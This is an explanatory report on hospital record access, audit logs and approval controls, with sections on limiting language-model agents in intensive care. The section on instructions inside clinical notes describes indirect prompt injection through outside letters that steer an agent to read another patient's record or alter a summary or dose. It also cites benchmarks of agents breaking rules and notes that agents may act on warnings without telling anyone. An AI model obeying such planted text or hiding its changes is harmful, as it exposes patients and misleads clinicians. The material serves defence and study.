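Regulators had already criticised this solution. Helsetilsynet's *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt* describes a joint inspection by Norway's health supervisor and its data protection authority at Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen in May 2006. According to Hystad's summary, the causes they identified included wide access, granted so that staff would not have to use overrides, and access that did not expire when contact with the patient ended. The hospital therefore lacked time limits on access as much as it lacked narrower rules. The inspectors also blamed the small risk of being caught, poor knowledge of the duty of confidentiality, weak risk assessment, suppliers who had paid too little attention to the law, and designs that suited technicians better than clinicians.

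Haukeland was not unusual, since the data protection authority found breaches in access control at every hospital trust it inspected between 2005 and 2009. Hystad cites a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *I v. Finland*, as evidence that Finnish hospitals also gave relatively open access, and a Swedish report as evidence of the same pattern in Sweden. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, which has examined every county council and region in the country, puts an analysis of needs and risks first in its list of lessons. Without that analysis, a hospital has no basis for limiting what a physiotherapist, for example, can read.

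Some staff misuse wide access to records. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted reading a record at least once without a professional reason. In a later survey at Oslo University Hospital, the figure was 13.6% of 264. People tend to under-report misconduct, so the true figures are likely to be higher. But the first survey also found that 26.5% had been unable to do a task because they lacked access. Access in the same hospital can be too wide for some patients' records and too narrow for others, and widening it for everyone does not protect the patients whose records are already too open.

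### Reading the log afterwards

Norwegian hospitals defended wide access by arguing that logging every view would deter misuse and help them find staff who broke the rules. But the volume of views makes the logs hard to check. Rikshospitalet's staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those lookups used an override, reviewing each for one minute would take 2,500 hours, or about a month's full-time work for sixteen people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation, likewise found that auditing every override at a large hospital would be unfeasible, and that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

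So hospitals check a small selection of the times a record was opened, either at random or because the patient is famous or has asked who opened it. Rodrigues and colleagues write that hospitals rarely use the audit functions unless they need to investigate a serious breach. Hystad, who surveyed clinicians and system managers in several rounds, also concluded that hospitals did not systematically follow up the long logs of overrides.

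Software can narrow the search by comparing each view with patterns of normal use and giving a high score to views that depart from them. For instance, a view might score high if a nurse opens the record of someone who shares the nurse's home address and has no appointment on the nurse's ward. Oslo University Hospital ran a pilot of such software that ended in 2012. The project team wrote 17 scenarios of suspicious behaviour and tested eight. The software scored about 7.3 million views and gave an especially high score to 150 of them, about one in 49,000. Heads of department pursued 29 of the 150 further.

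That is 19%, the closest figure to a measured precision (the share of flagged views that are truly improper). It is imperfect because managers may pursue cases that turn out to be innocent or drop cases that were improper. The pilot could not measure how many improper views the software missed.

Some arithmetic with invented rates shows why missed cases matter. Suppose one view in 10,000 is improper, which makes 730 among the 7.3 million. If a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one proper view in a thousand, then

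precision = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms) = 584 ÷ (584 + 7,299) ≈ 7%

The hospital would have nearly 7,900 cases to investigate and would clear 93 of every 100 people it questioned. A stricter threshold, like the one in Oslo, produces a list that managers can work through, but a list of 150 could include at most about a fifth of the 730, even if every flag were correct. Such detection can deter staff and catch flagrant cases, but it cannot replace limits on who gets access.

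Logging can also deter staff from reading information they need. In the first of the two Norwegian surveys, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. At Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something. Neither survey established whether any patient was harmed. Hesitation is still a risk in intensive care, where a doctor may have to assess the heart of a patient they have never met. A hospital that expects staff to use break-the-glass emergency access should tell them plainly that justified use will not count against them.

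### A narrower override

The Norwegian emergency override opens nearly everything. Muslim and Grégoire, whose 2026 framework lets patients decide who may read their records, propose an override that opens only what the emergency seems to require. It starts from measurements instead of a typed reason. The clinician signs in, a biometric reading identifies the patient, and bedside devices send values such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. Fixed rules turn these into a set of active emergency states, for example hypoxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen. A table prepared in advance links each state to the labels on past episodes of care that are relevant to it:

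permitted labels = { l : some active state s is linked to l in the table }

A separate authority then issues a signed token that names the clinician, the patient, the permitted labels and an expiry time. The record system returns only episodes with a matching label and logs the use of the token. The calculation excludes the patient's own refusals, so a restriction the patient set years earlier cannot block emergency care.

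Muslim and Grégoire tested this in simulation on synthetic records, and no hospital has taken part. In records of 500 items, the override disclosed from 7% of the items (for low blood sugar) to 22% (for major injury). In records of 1,000 items, it disclosed 4.5% to 14.6%. These figures measure how much the system withheld, but no clinician judged whether the withheld items mattered. A wrong label could hide the one letter that describes a dangerous drug reaction. Mrs Pryce's condition, septic shock, was not among the six emergencies tested, so somebody would have to add it to the table before the design could serve her.

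Abnormal measurements are also weak evidence in intensive care, where nearly every patient has them. The design addresses the rarer of the two Norwegian problems. A doctor who needs to read an outside test result for a stable patient has no abnormal measurement to submit, and almost all of the 54,000 overrides were for needs of this kind. A better team list and a standing reason for each kind of visiting specialist would help in these cases.

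### One login and thousands of reads

A hospital-wide early-warning score greatly increases the number of entries in the access log. If it rereads 600 records every 15 minutes, it produces 2,400 reads an hour and more than 1.7 million a month, all logged under the same service account. That is more than the whole staff of Rikshospitalet produced in October 2010.

Pattern detection then works poorly, because it looks for people who open records outside their normal range, and this account normally opens every patient's record at every hour. If a nurse uses a chat window on this account to ask about a neighbour on the surgical ward, the log shows only another read by an account that opened the same record ten minutes earlier and will open it again in five. If the neighbour later asks the hospital who has seen the record, the log will show the program's name instead of the nurse's.

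The log has to record the software's identity separately from the user's so that each read can be attributed to a person and a purpose. The NHI Management Group, an industry body concerned with software identities, advises hospitals to log both, and to log a workflow account's actions as distinctly as a nurse's. The log also needs to record why each read took place and who saw the result, which this advice leaves out. The table shows a fuller entry for two reads of Mrs Pryce's record on the same night.

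| The log records | When the resident's agent reads | When the score reads |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The intensive care agent | The early-warning score |
| Person | The night resident | None |
| Trigger | The resident's question at 02:04 | The timer at 02:15 |
| Registered purpose | Treating this patient | Finding patients who are deteriorating |
| Data returned | Pressures, pump rates, results, six notes | Vital signs and laboratory results |
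| Rule that allowed it | The on-call rota, as it stood at 02:04 | The account's permission for these data types |
| Who saw the output | The night resident | Her nurse at 02:20 |

The trigger lets a reviewer group entries, since one question may lead an agent to open forty documents and these should appear as one event. The log should keep the rule as it stood at the time because team lists change at every handover. A read that was proper at two in the morning can look improper at noon, when the resident has gone home and is no longer on the list. The purpose is still only what the hospital registered or the user stated, but a reviewer can test it against the question. The questions contain clinical details, so the log needs its own access limits.

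The measure in the last row does the most to make audits useful again. Of the score's 1.7 million reads a month, the ones that matter to privacy are mainly the few shown on a screen, where named people see them. If the hospital runs its pattern detection on who saw what, it can again pick out the nurse with two patients who has looked at a third. The service account then needs a different check, for reads that have no trigger or fall outside its registered data types. Software can run that check on every entry because it doesn't require judging anyone's motives.

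All of this depends on the systems passing the details along. The NHI Management Group warns that record systems, imaging systems and outside portals often write inconsistent fields to their logs. If any system along the way drops the resident's name, the remaining entries show only the service account, and nobody can reconstruct the name afterwards with certainty. A hospital can test this before buying a tool by having a staff member ask it a question about a test patient, then looking for the staff member's name in the log.

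## Enforcing access limits on language-model agents

An access log only records what an agent has already read. To stop the agent from opening the wrong record, a hospital has to apply its rule before each action. Suppose the night resident's agent may open only the records of patients the resident's care team is treating. The hospital can write that rule into the agent's instructions, have a second language model judge each step the agent proposes, or have a policy engine compare each request with fixed rules. Suppliers may call all three "guardrails", but only the policy engine can guarantee that a forbidden action is blocked.

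### What each place can guarantee

A language model receives its instructions as text, along with the user's question and anything retrieved from the record. Training makes the model likely to follow the instructions, but nothing forces it to. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested an airline's customer-service agent whose instructions contained the airline's rules. The agent broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of runs with GPT-4o and 20% with the newer GPT-5, though the researchers could not classify another 10% of the GPT-5 runs.

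Later models may well do better, but rare errors add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step breaks a rule with probability q, and the steps are independent, then over n steps

P(at least one breach) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent made an error on one in 1,000 documents (an invented rate) and had to open 40 documents to answer a question, the chance of a breach would be about 3.9%. A unit that asked 100 such questions a night would expect about four breaches.

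A second model can catch many of these errors. Unlike fixed rules, it can also judge meaning, for instance whether a summary claims something that the notes do not support. But its judgment is also a prediction and will sometimes be wrong.

A policy engine compares the fields of a request, such as the patient number and the type of data, with its rules. It gives the same answer every time, whatever the agent's reasons for asking. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a permission layer of this kind for agents in general. It works by subtraction. For each action, the software takes everything the request needs and removes everything the agent has permission for:

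allow only if needed − granted = ∅

If the agent asks to read Mrs Pryce's results and notes but has permission to read only her results, the layer refuses the request. Permission to create an order would not let the agent read the notes, because the layer checks each type of action separately.

Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted and promise only that the layer will enforce the permissions it receives. They call access control "necessary but insufficient". If the rota lists the wrong doctor, the engine will deny access to the right one. Permitted data can also reveal things about people whose records are closed. Mrs Pryce's family history, for example, may mention her daughter's illness.

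| Where the rule is | What it can guarantee | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Nothing, though good models usually comply | Tone, and the order in which to work |
| A second model | Nothing, though it may catch most breaches | Whether a summary matches the notes |
| A policy engine | Refusal of every request that breaks a rule, if all requests pass through it and its data are correct | Patients, data types, actions and required fields |

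### Instructions inside a clinical note

Intensive care notes contain many instructions. For example, a doctor in the emergency department might have written "start vasopressin if pressure stays below 60" for a colleague at the bedside. If a resident later asks an agent a question and the agent retrieves that note, the model receives both the question and the note as text and has to infer which is a request. It usually gets this right, but it could treat the old instruction as a command and draft an order that nobody is asking for now.

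Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately, in an attack that engineers call indirect prompt injection. Mrs Pryce's record contains text from outside the hospital, such as referral letters and messages from relatives. Someone without a login could include an instruction to the agent in one of them, and the agent might carry it out with the resident's permissions.

The hospital can instruct the agent to ignore commands in notes, but the model receives that instruction as more text and may not follow it. Text that misleads an agent can also mislead a second model that reads it. The policy engine is harder to influence because its rules are not part of the text the models read. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) gives this as a main reason for using a policy engine.

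Suppose a letter in Mrs Pryce's record contains an instruction for the agent to copy the notes of the man in the next bed into its summary. If her nurse is using the agent, the care-team rule blocks the request because the man is not the nurse's patient, but if the night resident is using it, the rule allows the request because the resident covers the whole unit. To block it in the resident's case too, the hospital needs another rule that limits each session to one patient's record.

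Even under that rule, a letter could still change what the agent does with the patient's own record. The agent could leave a blood culture out of its summary or draft the wrong dose without making any request outside its permissions. Hong and colleagues cite research systems that separate the control of an agent from the data it reads, so that retrieved text cannot change which steps it takes. This separation would suit a fixed task such as collecting the last six hours of results. It is harder to apply when the resident asks what to do next, because a sensible answer depends on what the notes contain.

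### GuardAgent and a benchmark from intensive care

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of these methods on intensive care data. The researchers started from an existing agent that answers questions about patients by writing code to search a database. They built a test called EICU-AC from eICU, a freely available database of records from many intensive care units. Each of its 316 examples pairs a question with one of three roles: physician, nursing or general administration. The correct response is to refuse if the answer needs any table or column that the role may not read.

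GuardAgent is a language-model agent that supervises another agent. It reads the access rules and the other agent's proposed steps, plans how to check the steps against the rules, then writes and runs a short program to do the check. The program compares lists exactly, which avoids some mistakes that a model makes when it reasons in words. In one example, answering a nurse's question required the diagnosis table, which nurses were not allowed to access. A model checking in words added that table to the nurse's permitted list and allowed the request, while GuardAgent refused it.

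GuardAgent decided correctly in 98.4% to 99.1% of examples, depending on which of four models it ran on. A second model without the code-writing step scored 92.1% to 98.4%, and rules in the agent's own instructions scored 65.8% to 87.9%. The published percentages for GPT-4 convert to these counts:

| Method, using GPT-4 | Forbidden requests granted (of 162) | Permitted requests refused (of 154) |
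|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 15 | 45 |
| Second model | 0 | 8 |
| GuardAgent | 4 | 0 |

GuardAgent had the highest accuracy, but all of its errors let someone see forbidden data. The second model made twice as many errors, but none disclosed forbidden data. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second model for psychiatric notes and GuardAgent for blood pressures, where a wrongful refusal does more harm. Access rules written into the agent's instructions did badly on both counts and also disrupted its ordinary work. With GPT-4, the agent granted and correctly answered only five of the 154 permitted questions (3.2%).

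EICU-AC tests whether a role may read certain tables and columns, but not whether the user belongs to the patient's care team. A physician's request for the laboratory results of a patient they are not treating therefore passes if physicians may read that table.

The rules are also partly artificial. Xiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT which data each role should see, and clinicians from a children's hospital in Ohio and a hospital in Beijing checked its suggestions. The researchers then changed every suggestion of "limited" access to no access for physicians and nurses and full access for administrators, so that each role had enough requests that should be refused and enough that should be granted. Mrs Pryce's nurse could not have looked up her diagnosis under these rules.

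The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023 and 2024, and its accuracy figures are a poor guide to how current models perform. Hong and colleagues still class GuardAgent among the methods that cannot give a guarantee, because a language model writes the checking program each time.

### Fixed rules for a record-keeping agent

Fixed rules need a policy precise enough to turn into code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent security and safety benchmarks and found that 49 stated no rules. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven had rules that someone could check against an agent's actions, and the researchers lacked the information to classify the other five.

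They then analysed 126 requirements from three benchmarks and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%). The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57 (60%), compared with 82% for airline bookings and 94% for an in-car voice assistant. Most of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. Code could not enforce requirements to avoid inventing information or to remain neutral and offer no medical judgement.

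The medical benchmark MedAgentBench contains 300 tasks, such as looking up results and ordering drugs. It had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues made one. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements. An automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms, produced more than 5,000 candidates, which the researchers sampled, merged and split to get another 38. Of the resulting 88 rules, 31 were out of scope, some because the agent's tools made them irrelevant. No clinician reviewed the policy, so a hospital might want quite different rules.

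Hong and colleagues ran the tasks on GPT-5 with three sets of tools. The agent's instructions always included the full policy, and a language model played the user. Hong and colleagues also wrote 50 adversarial tasks in which the user tried to get the agent to break a rule.

| Tools | Ordinary runs that broke a rule | Ordinary tasks completed | Adversarial runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
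| General web requests | 39% | 64% | 78% |
| Eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | 62% |
| The same eight tools with fixed rules | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The 23% is the most useful figure because it measures how often instructions failed when the agent already had sensible tools and nobody was trying to mislead it. Some of these breaches may have been harmless, since a run also counted as a breach if the agent could not supply information that a check required.

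The breach counts were bound to be zero because the software refused every request that broke one of 23 rules, and the researchers counted breaches of only those 23. They left out ten other enforceable rules, including rules on the right dosage units for each drug, because writing them required medical expertise. If Mrs Pryce's agent ordered vasopressin in milligrams instead of units, the run could still count as safe.

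The agent completed more tasks with fixed rules than without them, even though the rules could have made it less useful. The gain was statistically significant over the same tools without rules, but not over general web requests. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a stated reason lets the agent correct its request and try again. A third of the tasks still failed. The pressure in the adversarial tasks came from the user, so they did not test the threat of text hidden in a record.

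### The same policy in Cedar

Writing rules by hand takes time, and Hong and colleagues covered only 23 of the 88. Mondl and colleagues used language models to translate the same policy into Cedar, an access-rule language from Amazon Web Services. One model proposes rules, ordinary software checks them for errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the original meaning. The resulting rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones, but they leave out requirements that depend on judging the agent's wording, such as how it presents clinical reasoning. No language model takes part in the decisions once the rules are running. A mistranslated rule would still do damage, because the enforcement software would apply it as strictly as a correct one. Mondl and both co-authors work at Sondera, which also published that software.

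Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs. The agent tried to write to the record in 259 runs of ordinary tasks, and the engine blocked 253 of them. It also blocked all 99 adversarial runs that included a write.

These figures mainly reflect the lack of a recorded confirmation. Two rules require the user to confirm a write, and each fired 416 times, more than any other rule. Both check the same marker in the session's history, so one missing confirmation triggered both. A recorded agent cannot go back to the user after a refusal, and no clinician was there to ask. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100%. The test shows that the engine reliably refuses unconfirmed writes, but not how many properly confirmed orders it would let through.

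The engine also blocked many runs in which the agent only read data. Mondl and colleagues write that this cannot happen, but by their own totals, the engine blocked 173 of 300 ordinary runs with the eight specific tools, and only 79 of these included a write. One reason may be a rule that blocks any request for more than 50 entries at once, a threshold they chose themselves. An hourly chart of six vital signs passes 50 entries in nine hours, so Mrs Pryce's agent could hit this limit before the morning round.

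Mondl and colleagues found in field testing that developers tend to switch protections off when rules are too narrow. Norwegian hospitals similarly widened access to avoid overrides. The Cedar engine blocks the agent whenever the engine itself fails, whereas hospitals usually allow staff access when the control system fails. Blocking the agent is acceptable as long as the resident can still open the chart by hand.

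### One patient, one confirmation

Each session is limited to one patient. Cedar keeps no memory of earlier requests, so a separate program tracks the session. When the resident asks about Mrs Pryce, the agent's first request for her data makes her the session's patient. Cedar then refuses any request that names someone else. If a letter contains an instruction to open the neighbouring patient's record, the agent's request fails even though the resident's team also treats that patient.

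Like launching the tool from one open chart, this rule makes mix-ups between patients less likely. But at night, the resident cannot ask which of the unit's twenty patients need potassium, and has to start a new session for each one. Starting with the wrong patient is a more serious problem. If the agent first opens the record of another Joan Pryce, the engine will keep allowing access to that record and block the right one. A companion rule reduces this risk. When a search finds several patients, it blocks further work until the agent has narrowed the results to one.

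Neither rule requires the user to be on the patient's care team. A curious employee could open a session for any of the hospital's 600 inpatients without breaking the one-patient rule. The hospital has to add the care-team requirement itself.

The confirmation rule applies when the agent tries to save the vasopressin order. The engine checks that the agent has restated the patient's identity during the session and that the resident has confirmed in the latest message. If either is missing, the engine refuses the save. The agent can then ask the resident to confirm that the order is for Joan Pryce, with her hospital number and date of birth, and try again. Other rules require the agent to stop after an error and not to repeat a failed write. A hospital would have to check that the engine does not count its own refusal as a failure, because that would prevent the second attempt.

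According to its description, the rule requires the resident to confirm the exact content, but the marker that the engine checks covers only the patient's identity and a reply. The resident could therefore confirm an order for 0.03 units a minute, and the agent could then save one for 0.3. The program also relies on word patterns in the user's messages, for example to decide whether somebody has checked for allergies. It would be safer for the record system to show the final order on its own screen and tie the resident's approval to that exact text.

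Another rule in the set blocks any drug order whose status is not "active", because Hong and colleagues' test server required that status. Under this rule, Mrs Pryce's agent could not save a draft for the resident to sign, but it could place an active order after a confirmation in the chat. A hospital would need to reverse the rule so that the agent can create only drafts.

### Agents that work through the screen

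A policy engine can refuse only the requests that reach it, and an agent that clicks through the ordinary record screens may never send it any. Sharma and Grossman's layer addresses this by linking parts of a web page to the permissions they require, so it can give an agent access to only some of the page.

In a hospital, the record supplier would have to label which parts of each screen belong to which patient, and which button signs an order. The hospital could then let the agent fill in the vasopressin order but block it from pressing that button. Sharma and Grossman trust applications to label these elements accurately, and a single mislabelled button could undo the limit. They demonstrated the method on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involved a calendar and a payment wallet, both far simpler than a patient record. For now, giving the agent a separate login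 that cannot sign orders is probably more dependable.

### Treating agents as insiders

Healthcare guidance in the United States has begun to treat agents more like staff than ordinary software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) covers the risks hospitals take on with AI suppliers and recommends controls such as security attestations from suppliers and fail-safe requirements for clinical systems.

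Imprivata's *Agentic AI in Healthcare needs an identity strategy* (2026) recommends that hospitals treat agents as a new category of insider. It compares an agent that has excessive access to patient records with a compromised member of staff. Imprivata sells software for managing agents' identities, so it has an interest in this view, but the comparison is sound because an agent misled by a letter already has a valid login and does not have to break in as an intruder would.

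Imprivata's one-page summary, *When AI Agents Enter Healthcare, They Need an Identity*, lists the council's five areas of control. Each agent needs its own identity with defined limits, and hospitals should protect its credentials as strictly as those of a privileged service account. They should also record each agent's normal behaviour, watch for departures from it and restrict the agent's access to patient records. Monitoring usefully supplements fixed rules because it can catch actions that no rule covers. For example, if Mrs Pryce's agent usually reads forty documents for a question and suddenly reads four hundred, someone should find out why.

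Hospitals also need to assign responsibility for the rules. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), published in May, recommends a dedicated AI committee for hospitals with 500 beds or more and lets small ones use existing committees. Under the guide, which is voluntary, clinicians must have authority over decisions that affect care, not just an advisory role, and boards should set the highest level of autonomy that agents may have in clinical decisions without the board's specific knowledge. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) announced broader guidance on agents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and international partners.

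The council's most specific advice for intensive care, as Imprivata reports it, is that AI should recommend changes to drugs and orders but not carry them out by itself. A draft order fits this advice, but an active order that the agent places after a one-word reply in a chat is much harder to reconcile with it, even if every rule in the engine allows the order.

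## Approval before orders and procedures

Several people must act on the agent's draft order for vasopressin before Mrs Pryce can receive the drug. Each of them can approve, correct or refuse the order, and each takes time while her blood pressure is too low. An invasive procedure needs a different set of approvals, and some treatments run for hours on approval a doctor gave in advance.

### From draft to bedside

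An infusion order includes the drug, concentration and starting rate, and usually an instruction for changing the rate. The agent can fill in all of these and attach the measurements it relied on, such as the pressure of 58 at two o'clock. The resident needs ordering rights to sign the order, which hospitals grant by profession and training, within the limits of national law.

Many record systems check an order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs at signing, and display a warning if something conflicts. Others check earlier, while someone is still filling in the order. Earlier checks are risky when an agent fills in the order, because the agent receives the warning and may change the order or carry on without telling anyone. The resident should see every warning at signing, including those the agent has already responded to.

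The pharmacist reads the signed order against the full drug list and checks, among other things, whether vasopressin can run through the same IV line as the other infusions. The nurse scans the barcodes on the wristband and the syringe, sets the pump and, for a high-risk drug, asks a second nurse to check the settings. In some hospitals, the record system sends the rate to the pump and the nurse only confirms it. This prevents typing errors, but a wrong rate in the agent's draft can then reach the pump without anyone typing it.

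| Step | What an agent may prepare | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The order's fields and the measurements behind them | Deciding that the patient needs the drug |
| Signature | A comparison with the current orders | Signing, with ordering rights |
| Pharmacist check | Kidney function, interacting drugs, shared tubing | Accepting or querying the order |
| Nurse check | The order displayed beside the pump settings | Identifying the patient, and comparing the drug and pump with the order |
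| Administration | A running record of pressures and rates | Starting the infusion and responding to its effects |

A doctor approves a dose for a patient in a particular condition. If an emergency at another bed keeps the resident away until 02:50, Mrs Pryce's pressure may have risen to 70 by then, but the draft will still show 58. For fast-acting drugs, the system could let drafts expire after perhaps 15 minutes, or fetch the latest values and display any change before accepting a signature.

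### A central line

Suppose staff have been giving the noradrenaline through a short cannula in Mrs Pryce's forearm, where a leak could damage the tissue. The intensivist now wants a central line, a long catheter whose tip lies in a large vein near the heart, but placing one requires more than a signed order.

Before a procedure, someone has to establish that it is indicated, meaning that the benefit outweighs the risks. A central line can puncture an artery, collapse a lung or cause a bloodstream infection. The agent can gather the platelet count, clotting tests, recent doses of blood thinners and notes about earlier lines, but a doctor still has to examine the veins with ultrasound and decide whether to place the line.

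The operator then needs privileges, which are the hospital's permission for a particular clinician to perform a particular procedure, alone or under supervision. The resident may be allowed to order vasopressin but not to place a central line alone. Software can look up a clinician's privileges reliably if the hospital keeps its list current.

Mrs Pryce is sedated and cannot consent, so the team has to ask whoever may legally decide for her. If they cannot reach anyone and waiting would endanger her, doctors can generally proceed under an emergency exception and record why. The exception does not cover treatment she has validly refused. An agent could help by searching years of letters for such a refusal, finding her daughter's telephone number and drafting the consent form. A clinician has to hold the conversation and judge whether the emergency leaves time for it.

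Just before the first incision or needle, the whole team stops and confirms aloud who the patient is, what they are about to do, and where. Anyone present can halt the procedure. An agent can display the checklist but should not tick the boxes from the record, because the pause is for comparing the record with the person on the bed.

### Approving limits instead of actions

Before the resident opened the agent, the nurse had already raised the noradrenaline twice without asking anyone. The original order allowed this. It might let the nurse set any rate from 0.05 to 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute to keep the pressure at 65 or more, and require a call to the resident at the top of the range. Intensive care units use many such standing protocols, for example to replace potassium when a blood test shows a low level. A hospital committee usually approves the wording, and a doctor activates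 the protocol for a patient. From then on, each action has approval in advance if it meets the conditions:

allow(a, s) = a ∈ L ∧ s ∈ C ∧ now < expiry

Here *a* is the proposed action, *s* is the patient's state, *L* is the set of permitted actions, and *C* is the set of conditions under which the approval holds.

In a closed-loop device, software applies the limits. An insulin pump can read blood glucose and adjust its own infusion rate, and a ventilator can adjust its pressures and oxygen to keep the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide within target ranges. Staff could not approve every change. If a device made one every five minutes, it would make 288 a day for each patient and 5,760 in a twenty-bed unit. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take 48 hours of staff time every day.

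A doctor who approves one dose judges it against the patient's present state, but approving limits means considering every state the patient might enter before the approval expires, and the worst action the limits permit in each. Suppose Mrs Pryce's insulin may run at up to 6 units an hour, which is safe while she receives liquid feed through a tube. If the tube blocks, the same rate could lower her glucose dangerously even though the pump has stayed within its limits. C should have included a running feed. Bad measurements cause similar problems. If a nurse draws blood from a line that carries glucose, the reading will be falsely high and the pump will give more insulin.

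In *INTELLiVENT-ASV*, Hamilton Medical advertises a closed-loop ventilation mode that turns the clinician "from a knob-turner into a supervisor". The INTELLiPOWER randomised crossover trial tested this mode in three Dutch intensive care units and one Swiss unit. Each patient had three hours of it and three hours of conventional ventilation. The researchers measured mechanical power, the energy the ventilator delivers to the lungs each minute, which may injure them if it is high. *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that the closed-loop mode reduced mechanical power in patients who were making no effort to breathe, but that there was no difference across all patients combined.

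Three hours is too short to see whether patients do better. The much larger ACTiVE trial, published in JAMA as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), randomised 1,514 adults and analysed 1,201. It counted the days on which they were alive and off the ventilator in the first 28. Staff in the comparison group adjusted the ventilator by hand under a standard protocol. Both groups therefore worked within rules approved in advance, and the trial compared how well a device and staff applied them. To test the approval itself, a trial would need one group in which the device made its changes and another in which it only proposed them.

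A closed-loop ventilator works from a few measured numbers and controls a few settings, while a language-model agent also reads free text and can choose among thousands of actions. Experience with such devices is therefore not evidence for giving an agent similar freedom. If a hospital lets an agent carry out pre-approved steps, as Ye and colleagues expect, it should choose steps whose limits a policy engine can check, such as a potassium dose based on a potassium result from the past hour.

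### What happens when software blocks an order

The best trial evidence on blocking orders comes from hospital-wide studies of ordinary software, not studies of AI or of intensive care specifically. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can cause serious bleeding, but some patients need both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the researchers used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

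A trial randomised 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to a block on ordering warfarin together with an interacting antibiotic, or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the block group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other. The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after six months, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that none came to harm.

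If the block group had responded at the 13.5% rate, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have had the desired response. The block therefore produced about 85 extra changes in prescribing, with one known delay for every 21 of them. The trial did not measure how many bleeds these changes prevented, so it does not show whether they justified the delays. Its main outcome also could not distinguish good results from bad ones, because it counted a patient who went without a necessary drug for an hour as a success.

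The ethics board at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The two hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist call, and Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs. A pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the combination and let the order through within a minute. An agent's draft could trigger the same kind of call if it conflicted with a rule, provided that somebody is available to answer at night.

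Most warnings don't block anything, and doctors override nearly all of them. Wong, Amato and colleagues studied these overrides in intensive care, again with ordinary software, and first reviewed more than 47,000 overridden warnings from past records. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and they identified only seven injuries from drugs, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the American government's patient-safety site.

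Researchers followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from July 2016 to April 2017. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 88.5% of the 24,231 warnings, of five types, that the record system displayed when they signed orders. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 selected overrides against criteria set in advance and found 81.6% appropriate. When the patient received the drug after an override, definite or possible injuries followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.74% of appropriate ones.

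The difference is large, but only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and many were heart tracings that had passed a danger threshold rather than symptoms. The two rates also imply that about three-quarters of the injuries followed overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate, because there were so many of those overrides. Stopping every inappropriate override would therefore not have prevented most of the injuries.

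Prescribers overrode only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, compared with 97.1% of those about kidney function. Half the overridden kidney warnings that the researchers examined concerned potassium, magnesium and other electrolytes, and the researchers judged those warnings clinically unimportant. The hospital's previous system, built in-house, had not displayed them. When a commercial system replaced it, the number of warnings rose about fivefold, partly because the hospital lost years of local adjustment. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes a similar pattern for maximum-dose warnings in intensive care, where almost 90% of overrides were appropriate and insulin was the most common drug.

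An agent could easily add to this load. If it attaches three cautions to every draft, the resident will soon dismiss them as quickly as the kidney warnings. Anyone who adds a warning should be able to say how often it will change an order, and should remove it if it almost never does.

### When a second person checks

In many hospitals, two nurses double-check the patient, drug, dose and pump settings before one of them gives a high-risk drug. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information, perhaps by saying "this is 0.03 units a minute, yes?", and the second nurse is likely to agree.

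Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded each check, and a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked compared the doses with the records to find errors. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
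|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

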